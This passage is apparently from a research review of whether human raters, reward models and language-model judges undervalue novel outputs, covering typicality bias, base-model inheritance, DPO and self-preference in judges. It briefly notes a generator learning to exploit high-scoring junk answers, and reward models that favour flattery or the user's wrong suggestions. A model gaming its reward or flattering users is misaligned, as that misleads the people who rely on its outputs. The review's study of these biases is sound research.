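The low ratings at the low-likelihood end, where novel outputs are, are little evidence of bias, because the crowdworkers were right to dislike nonsense. To measure a penalty on novel outputs, researchers would need a reasonable number of good but improbable texts, and a sample chosen only by likelihood will contain very few.

Most published responses to the paper concern its remedy, a prompt that asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did no better than asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 1,000 answers per question, the original prompt covered 92.0% on a set of simple questions, against 94.1% for the plain request. This result does not affect the estimate of α. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts the typicality finding but shows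 that fine-tuned models can be more varied than their target data, depending on the model and dataset. Repeating the HelpSteer regression with controls for length and coherence would be more informative than either study.

Given the older psychology research, α seems likely to be positive, but its size is uncertain. The figures of 0.57 and 0.65 are best read as the combined effect of typicality and any merits that accompany it but that the correctness score misses.

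### Experts reading research

Experts might do better, since they can check an unfamiliar idea against what they know. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real grant competition in medical research. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to score, which gave 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had not appeared together in earlier literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Proposals close to the evaluator's own specialty also received lower scores, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the familiar. Experts may see more flaws in work they know well.

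The random assignment makes the finding about specialties strong, because near and distant experts scored the same proposals. It helps less with novelty, because this measure treats a proposal as equally novel for everyone who reads it. The low scores for novel proposals might partly reflect weaker proposals, and nobody funded all 150 to see which ones worked.

In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied how papers published in 2001 were later cited. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. About 11% of the papers made any new combination. The most novel papers were more likely than others to eventually be among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be among them in the first three years, and they had appeared in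 journals with lower impact factors. Much of their recognition came from other fields. An evaluator who relied on the journal's standing or on early citations would have undervalued them. Citations also reflect human judgment, and a paper can attract them because it is useful, fashionable or wrong.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used language models to measure novelty. They computed the perplexity of more than two million abstracts published just after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not have memorized them. Replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that the measure captures more than phrasing.

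Across 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, average ratings rose slightly with perplexity. The correlation was as low as 0.03 for one of the four language models used to measure perplexity, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. High-perplexity papers were more likely to receive extremely high ratings and, under three of the four models, less likely to receive extremely low ones. Award-winning papers also had higher perplexity than the rest.

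The slightly higher ratings for unusual submissions are hard to reconcile with a heavy penalty on improbable work, at least at those conferences. But researchers have usually spent months deciding that a strange paper is worth submitting, while a language model's strange outputs have had no such selection. If the unusual submissions were better on average than the ordinary ones, reviewers could have penalized them for being unusual and still rated them slightly higher.

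Reviewers were also less sure about the high-perplexity papers, and their comments contained more words such as "perhaps" and "might". They also disagreed more in their ratings, although the gap between the highest and lowest scores for a paper was significantly larger under only two of the four models.

Disagreement among reviewers can cause false rejections even when no individual reviewer is biased. Suppose one paper gets scores of 6, 6 and 6 and another gets 9, 6 and 3. Both average 6, but a committee that rejects any paper with a score below 5 will reject the second. If improbable work divides reviewers more, a rule like this will reject it more often than probable work with the same average score.

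The pattern also depends on the field. Zhang and Evans found that in the arts and humanities, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. A surprising abstract might indicate a new method in physics but an obscure subject in history, so this finding doesn't show that humanities scholars are more biased.

The conditions under which people judge also seem to matter. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012) made some participants feel uncertain, for instance by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they got extra pay. These participants said they valued creativity, but in a test of quick associations they linked creativity with unpleasant words more than they linked practicality with them. In a second experiment, participants wrote an essay arguing either that problems have only one correct solution or that they have many. Those who had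 argued for one solution rated a running shoe that adjusted the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot as less creative than the others did. Rating a running shoe is very different from judging a research proposal, but a reviewer with one grant to give and a reputation to protect is probably uncertain in a similar way.

Ratings collected by Saakyan and colleagues suggest that professional writers don't avoid unusual wording when they look specifically for originality. The researchers also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects model-written text, and found no evidence that its scores predicted how creative the expressions were. The question raters are asked may therefore matter a good deal, since asking whether a passage is original encourages them to credit strangeness in a way that asking whether it is helpful doesn't.

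### When experts overrate new ideas

Experts can also make the opposite mistake. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the study that did not impress Goedecke, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas by people and by a language model without knowing which was which. Before the review, a model rewrote all the ideas in one style, which should have removed most differences in fluency. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, but rated them slightly lower on feasibility.

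The model's ideas were also very repetitive, with only about 200 distinct ideas among the 4,000 it generated on a topic. A reviewer who reads a handful of ideas can't see this, and may give a high novelty score to one that the model produces repeatedly. Such an idea is new to the reviewer but fairly likely under the generator, so it isn't novel in the sense used here.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

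The first reviewers apparently gave credit for promised results that the experiments didn't produce. People also made the second judgment. They could see the results, which is a large improvement, but they still had to decide how new and exciting those results were. With only 43 projects, some of the difference may also come from which researcher happened to get which idea.

Non-experts may also overrate memorized text. Padmakumar and colleagues, who gave the example of the copied poem, cite this as a reason not to rely on human preference alone, but they report no experiment with novice raters. The typicality model gives a rough estimate of the effect. The recited passage in the previous section averaged 0.08 nats of surprise per token, against about 1.9 for an ordinary story. With α at 0.57, raters would prefer the recited text about 74 times in 100 even if both were equally good. This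 applies the estimate of α to a much larger difference than is typical in HelpSteer, so the true figure could be quite different. A rater who likes a well-written memorized poem has still judged its quality correctly, and may be wrong only about who wrote it.

### What people can judge and tests cannot

Some outputs are good partly because of how people react to them. A joke that nobody finds funny has failed, and no test could show otherwise. This makes r_true hard to separate from the rater's response, and part of α may reflect genuine merit, since jokes work better when listeners can follow them.

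A rater's first reaction to a work can differ from how its intended audience eventually reacts. If repetition increases liking, as Zajonc found, raters may like a strange piece of music more on the fifth hearing than on the first. A rating given after one hearing captures only the first reaction. Developers could ask raters to rate unfamiliar work a second time, although this would cost more and would probably raise the scores of some bad work too.

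People also have to judge whether the task was worth doing. A test suite can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but someone has to decide whether the list needed sorting and notice if the instructions left out an important case. A mathematician can judge that a valid theorem is uninteresting, or that a failed proof contains an idea worth saving. Such judgments are often most useful for unexpected outputs, because no one has written a test for them yet.

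A rater can also ask the generator to explain a strange proposal, then revise the verdict. This could keep the rater from rejecting some good outputs that look like mistakes at first, but the rater could also accept a bad output because its explanation is fluent.

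## Reward models trained on human preferences

During training, a reward model takes over the raters' job, so any habit they have of marking down unfamiliar work may pass into its scores. The same tilt could also come from the language model that developers build the reward model out of. Together these give an argument that reward models will undervalue novel outputs:

1. Of two equally good answers, raters tend to choose the more familiar one.
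2. A model fitted to raters' choices reproduces this tendency.
3. The reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, and the text that this model finds likely affects the scores.
4. The generator learned from much the same text, so it finds much the same things likely.

Therefore, among equally good answers, scores rise with the generator's likelihood.

There are two arguments here. The first is that raters have a tilt and the reward model learns it from their data. The second concerns the base model and would apply even if every rater were fair. The raters' tilt is probably real, although its size α is uncertain for the reasons given in the previous section. The other premises need their own evidence.

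### Do reward models copy the raters?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models trained on Skywork's public preference data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters picked that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they picked that answer 54.4% of the time.

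The researchers then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

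Reward models pick up biases in the data but don't reproduce them accurately. Some exaggeration is to be expected. If raters choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time and nothing else separates the two answers, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model adds only 0.18 to that answer's score. But anyone who then picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the one with jargon every time the two are otherwise equal, and equal merit is the case that matters for novel outputs. This can't explain the difference in sign, though, because people on average leaned slightly against the exaggerated features.

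Reward models trained on human preferences can also favor longer outputs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, using readers' upvotes as the preferences. In the raw pairs, the preferred story was the longer one 65.25% of the time. A reward model trained without correcting for this chose the longer story in most cases, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often.

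Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. An older model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. The newer model penalized padding so heavily that it often preferred the incorrect solution.

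None of these experiments measured familiarity. Length and list formatting are also unusually easy to detect, so a network might learn a preference for them more readily than a preference for likely text. Still, there is no obvious reason why it would not learn both.

### Love, freedom and the base model

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a score instead of next-token probabilities. The internal states that produced those probabilities remain, and training on preferences only partly changes them.

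Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of the base model in ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They used exhaustive token search, a method from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The researchers pose a question that calls for a one-word answer, have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model had given its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Neither answer is better than the other, so merit is unlikely to explain the difference.

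For the new study, the researchers used 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a psychologists' dictionary of terms for individual achievement, such as "success", and for relationships, such as "friends". For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. Both kinds of model had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model and five and none for a Gemma-based model.

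The researchers then examined the language models that the reward models were built on. They took 82 nouns from the dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the log-probability that each language model gave them as answers. Llama 3.2 3B ranked the achievement words higher and Gemma 2 2B the relationship words, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this split, so it existed before any preference training.

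That is good evidence that something carries over, but the comparison is between families of models and doesn't establish that more probable words get higher scores within any one reward model.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

The ten public models differ in their training, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and some gap remained at the end.

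The researchers repeated the training on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, which became small at roughly 100,000 pairs. Developers can exceed that number, since the full second dataset contains about 850,000 pairs.

Two results suggest that more data may not always be enough. A reward model built on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family leaned even more towards relationship words than the Gemma one. Its gap with the other two remained at the largest amount of data, and with the Skywork pairs it seemed to widen during training. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed strikingly. However, that team had kept the original output layer and added a training term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve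 the base model's leanings, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

The training method may matter in the controlled runs too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model. Their runs also used small models, although the public reward models showed the split at up to 27 billion parameters.

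The experiment's main limitation is its use of one-word answers. These can be searched completely, without sampling, but few real requests call for a single word, and the two model families split text into tokens differently. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, which is some reassurance. For judging novel outputs, it matters more that "love" and "freedom" are both very ordinary answers. The experiment shows that the base model can influence a choice between two familiar options, but it doesn't test how reward models score a good answer that almost no one would think of.

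### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Some developers don't train a separate reward model at all. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the generator learns from the preference pairs directly. The method starts from the training objective in the first section, which rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The exact solution of that objective is

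$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. DPO substitutes it for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the generator to maximize the probability of the raters' choices.

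Although this reward is computed from a language model's own probabilities, it need not favor probable outputs, because dividing by π_ref removes the prior. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every output has an implicit reward of zero. Suppose training doubles the probability of the "herring" line, from 0.00034 to 0.00068, and leaves the "fish" line at 0.203. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward of the "herring" line is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, while that of the "fish" line is still zero. The "herring" line now has the higher reward, even though the "fish" line remains about 300 times more probable.

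The formula alone therefore does not prove that a bias toward familiar text is inherited. Such a bias can still enter through the data, because a ratio fitted to the choices of raters who favor familiar text will increase with familiarity. The base model may also affect how the generator generalizes to answers outside the data. Both claims are about training and need to be tested with experiments.

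Christian and colleagues use the same kind of ratio differently, treating the log-ratio between Llama's and Gemma's probabilities as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Under mild conditions, such a reward exists for any two language models, so only the scores it assigns are informative. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

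Usable rankings required multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Without this weighting, the top and bottom of the rankings filled with junk that neither model would ever write. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other has a log-ratio of 6.9, which the weighting cuts to about 0.0000035. The weighting is sensible for comparing how two models usually behave, but it leaves out almost everything improbable, including good answers.

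### Whose likelihood do the scores follow?

The last premise, that the generator and the reward model's base learned from much the same text, is plausible for any two models trained on most of the public web. But the findings about "love" and "freedom", which support inheritance, also count against this premise. If Llama and Gemma had assigned the same probabilities, there would have been no split. A Gemma-based reward model scoring a Llama generator would pull it towards the outputs most probable under Gemma, which partly differ from those most probable under Llama.

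Correlations do not pass reliably along a chain. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.3 with the base model's likelihoods, which correlate at 0.7 with the generator's. The correlation between the scores and the generator's likelihoods would be 0.21 if they were related only through the base model's likelihoods. Otherwise it could be anything from −0.47 to 0.89, so it is better to measure it directly.

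Fein and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, come closest to doing so. They took 2,400 prompts from real conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, which gave 4,800 outputs written by 24 language models. Five reward models scored every output. Ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families then supplied likelihoods. For each language model m, the researchers computed the log-likelihood of the output per byte, s_m, and subtracted the median of the same figure for the other nine:

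$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

A positive value means that model m assigns the text a higher probability than the other models do, which roughly means that the text is in m's style. The final step was to correlate this value with the reward. Most of the correlations differed significantly from zero, but they were small. Their average absolute value was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks outputs. Individual correlations were as large as 0.37 in absolute value, and they included both positive and negative ones.

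| Reward model | Correlation with its own base model's style | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.11 | +0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.19 | +0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.06 | +0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | +0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | not tested | +0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |

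All five reward models gave the biggest bonus to the style of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not the base of any of them. If they had simply inherited the likelihoods of their base models, the highest values would be in the first column of numbers. The preference data may have contained many answers in Qwen2.5-7B's style, or text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns a relatively high likelihood may be better. The rewards depend only partly on the base models' likelihoods, and for some styles the relationship is reversed.

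The measure also leaves out much of what the four-premise argument is about. Subtracting the median isolates style by removing the likelihood that models have in common, which is the part a generator is most likely to share with a reward model. If all ten models assign one answer a much higher likelihood than another, by the same margin, both answers have a Δs of zero for every model, and the correlation can't reflect a preference for the likelier one, however strong. A correlation of 0.1 for style is thus compatible with a larger dependence on likelihood in general, or with none.

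The study didn't control for quality among its 4,800 outputs, and it didn't look for answers that were good but improbable. Its correlations also pool answers to different prompts, while a reward model usually has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Pooling can make a large difference, as the researchers found when they studied length. One earlier correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers, but among answers to the same prompt the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116.

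Fein and colleagues cite two further findings from Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average, and preference training worked better when the reward model and the generator shared a base model. The first finding fits the inheritance argument, but the second may have another cause, since a reward model that shares the generator's base might be better at judging the kind of text the generator writes. Either way, developers who follow the second finding will pair models whose likelihoods are as similar as possible, and any inherited bias would harm novel outputs most in that arrangement.

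### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases without retraining. They collected a reward model's internal states for answers with some feature and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. For any new answer with internal state h, they then subtracted the part of h that lies along that direction before computing the score:

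$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This correction worked well on hedging, which matters here because an honest writer tends to hedge an unusual claim. Without the correction, a generator that marks its unlikely suggestions as uncertain would lose reward even when they are right. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On one set of mathematics questions, the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. After the correction, the average penalty was close to zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was unchanged at 70.1%.

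The same method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user. The researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The wrong suggestion then got the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Subtracting a direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. The bias could also lower the scores of novel outputs, since a surprising correct answer will often contradict what the user expected.

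Fein and colleagues judged a linear correction inadequate for sensitivity to a model's style. They argue that style is entangled with content and can affect the reward in several ways that depend on the prompt. Their measurements support this less clearly than their conclusion suggests. A linear classifier using the internal states could tell the style groups apart only moderately well, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed one direction, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length, which they class as correctable. But a linear classifier can find only linear traces, so low scores don't show that the bias is gone if style affects the reward in more complicated ways.

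Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained their reward models with added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, to teach the models not to reward that feature. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon but rose slightly for list formatting and flattery. Teaching models not to reward likelihood this way would require many pairs in which the less likely answer is at least as good, and such pairs are hard to find.

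### Reward models for fiction

In fiction, readers often want to be surprised, so a reward model trained on their choices might learn to reward the unexpected. LitBench provides some evidence of this. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories, with both stories in a pair answering the same prompt. They used a pair only if the more popular story had been posted later, so it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. Their best reward models agreed with readers' votes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model they tested. When they trained a model to write out its reasons before choosing, accuracy dropped to 72%.

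The LitBench researchers read 50 of the story pairs themselves. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while some of the losers had confusing plots or strange diction. So readers may enjoy a surprising plot but dislike surprising wording. A reward model fitted to their votes could learn both preferences, and its scores would then have no simple relationship with likelihood, which depends on wording as well as plot. This is a guess, because LitBench includes no measurements of likelihood.

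The data also leave out overlooked stories, because Fein and colleagues removed every story with fewer than ten upvotes to reduce noise. Most of these were probably weak, but the filter would also have removed a strange and good story that few people finished, so the reward model could not have learned from it.

### Outputs unlike the preference data

Preference data determine a reward model's scores only for answers similar to the ones raters compared. For other answers, the model extrapolates. Raters almost never see novel outputs, so most of their scores are extrapolated, and these scores look no different from the rest.

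Christian and colleagues tested reward models on one-word answers, which are also unfamiliar inputs because preference data consist mainly of much longer replies. Two reward models trained on identical data scored these answers differently depending on their base models, and more data reduced the difference. This suggests that the base model influences scores where the preference data provide no guidance. If so, its influence would be strongest on the kinds of output that raters never saw.

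Unfamiliar outputs can also score high. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The top answers of their trained Gemma-based model included "Wonder" but also the rare word "sonder". The Llama-based model's top answer was "groot", and the Qwen-based model's was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "merchantability" as capitalized in software licenses. The lowest scores went mostly to obscure symbols and fragments of code. A generator in training can learn to exploit the improbable answers that score highest.

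Reward models also have difficulty with full-length texts. LitBench tested its best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, made up largely of edited drafts by language models. Its accuracy was 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this drop may be because different people had judged those texts by different criteria. LitBench also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. When people compared the stories that the reward model had ranked best and worst, they chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for the best and worst of such a large batch, unless the stories were all of similar quality.

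Evaluator B gave improbable text a fixed penalty, and it was also worse at telling good from bad when an output was improbable. These failures look more like the second fault. A reward model that is close to guessing has no consistent bias against strange writing, but it would still reject about half of the good strange stories it judged. Lowering the threshold for strange stories would let in bad ones at nearly the same rate as good ones.

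## Language models as judges, and panels of judges

A reward model learns its standards from comparisons and returns a number. A prompted judge is an ordinary chat model that gets its standards in the prompt, together with the outputs, and replies in words. Developers don't have to collect preferences first, and they can change the standards by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model. They can even tell the judge not to mark an output down for being strange. That instruction may not work, though, because the judge is itself a language model and may still favor text that is more probable under its own weights.

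*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three common formats for using a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. In direct assessment, it grades one output on a scale. In rubric-based grading, it answers yes or no to whether an output meets each specific requirement, such as containing no commas.

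Researchers often take a pairwise verdict from the judge's token probabilities. If the next token is "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.2, A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. They usually ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges tend to favor one position. In *Who Judges Matters*, the swap changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If a judge picked the same favorite with probability p in either order, it would contradict itself at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma 2 judge contradicted itself in 78.8% of pairs, so noise alone can't explain its verdicts, and it was mostly choosing whichever answer came first.

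Asking a judge for several scores at once can also make the scores less independent. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. The first score apparently determined the next. The critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop scores novelty, coherence and usefulness, and it would probably be better to ask for each in a separate prompt.

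### Do judges favor probable text?

Three papers from 2024 found that judges favor probable text more than people do. In the earliest, *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) had models grade corrections of ungrammatical sentences and sentences written from structured data. They put the judge's scores and human scores on the same scale, then correlated the difference between them with the sentence's log-likelihood.

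A correlation of zero would mean that the judge's disagreements with people were unrelated to likelihood. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.17 on the first task and 0.21 on the second. For GPT-3.5, it was 0.38 and 0.43, although Ohi and his co-authors had to use Llama's likelihoods because OpenAI didn't provide GPT-3.5's. Llama's likelihoods predicted GPT-3.5's errors better than Llama's own errors, which is consistent with models from different developers assigning high likelihood to much the same text. But the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole sentence, which falls with length, so a judge that underrated long sentences would also get a positive correlation.

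For the sentences written from structured data, both models showed the strongest effect when they graded relevance. This makes sense, since likelihood is fair evidence that a sentence is fluent but poor evidence that it reports the right facts. Ohi and colleagues then added to the prompt the eight human-scored examples where likelihood had skewed the judge's scores most. On the first task, Llama's correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32.

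Stureborg and his co-authors compared GPT-4 with experts who had rated the same summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it gave a 5. For summaries the experts gave those same ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of articles that were hard to predict, while the experts' ratings had no such pattern. An output on an unusual subject might therefore score lower, however well it treats the subject.

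Later work cites the third paper, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025, first posted in 2024), most for this idea. To explain self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own outputs, the paper used 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points violates equal opportunity, the condition that Hardt and colleagues defined for lenders.

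To find the cause, Wataoka and his co-authors sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared each judge's choices with people's. Most of the six open models chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and four of them did so more strongly than people. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges treated their own answers about the same as other models'. So a judge may favor its own text only because it assigns that text a high probability. They couldn't run this test on GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also followed perplexity more than people did, although the data contained no answers by these models.

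All three papers compare a judge with people, so they measure only how much more the judge favors familiar text than people do. If people also favor familiar text, a judge that matched them exactly would look unbiased on these measures while still marking novel outputs down.

### Self-preference under tighter controls

A judge can vote for its own answer because the answer is better. To test for bias, researchers therefore look at questions the judge answered incorrectly, where a vote for its own answer is a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that such mistakes are not enough to show bias, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to mark it, and its votes will then be wrong whoever wrote the answers.

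Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes that the judge's own answer gets count as self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, just 0.3 points more than for the replacements. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average was 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than for the replacements. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets, and attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference, on average, to the judge's uncertainty. The share varied widely, however. Gemma 2 9B kept about half of its self-preference on a set of general instructions, and the larger Qwen2.5 models kept some on several tasks.

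This finding is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. The control changes which model wrote the wrong answer, but the judge may assign about the same probability to another model's answer as to its own. If so, and if the judge favors more probable answers whenever it can't tell right from wrong, both wrong answers benefit about equally and the subtraction removes the effect. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly the judge's votes were split, not how probable the answers were, so their data can't show what an uncertain judge relies on.

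The 89.6% is also a problem for someone looking for novel outputs. These are votes for wrong answers over better ones on questions the judge couldn't solve, and many novel outputs will answer questions of this kind.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether strict criteria stop judges from favoring their own outputs. They gave judges a program and one unit test at a time, asked whether the program met the requirement, and checked the answers against real test results. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Most judges had a ratio above 1. GPT-5's was 20.15, which is high for a question with a definite answer, although it compares two small error rates because GPT-5 got 97% of these verdicts right. More reasoning did not reduce the ratio on a separate instruction-following benchmark, and Roytburg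 and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently.

In an appendix, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical conversations. If likelihood explained all self-preference, both would be 1. The result for code is evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, but it isn't decisive. A quarter of all outputs is a wide range, and a judge's own outputs may lie at the most probable end of it. The higher quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be reliable. Whether a judge recognized its own work made more difference. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it didn't.

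*Who Judges Matters* points to the opposite conclusion, since its controls for likelihood removed most of the favoritism between models of the same family. Its judges compared answers to open-ended requests and never rated their own outputs, so recognition had less chance to affect their verdicts. The study, which covers four families of open models and 9,312 judgments, also shows how easily quality can be mistaken for bias. All the judges, including Qwen's, supported Qwen's answers much more than other answers because Qwen's were the strongest. A fair comparison therefore keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Each family's answers then got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. The effect remained when human verdicts were added as a further control for quality.

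Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found similar results with images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's average score, all twelve favored their own captions, and some also favored captions from related models. Koyama and colleagues hypothesize that likelihood explains this preference.

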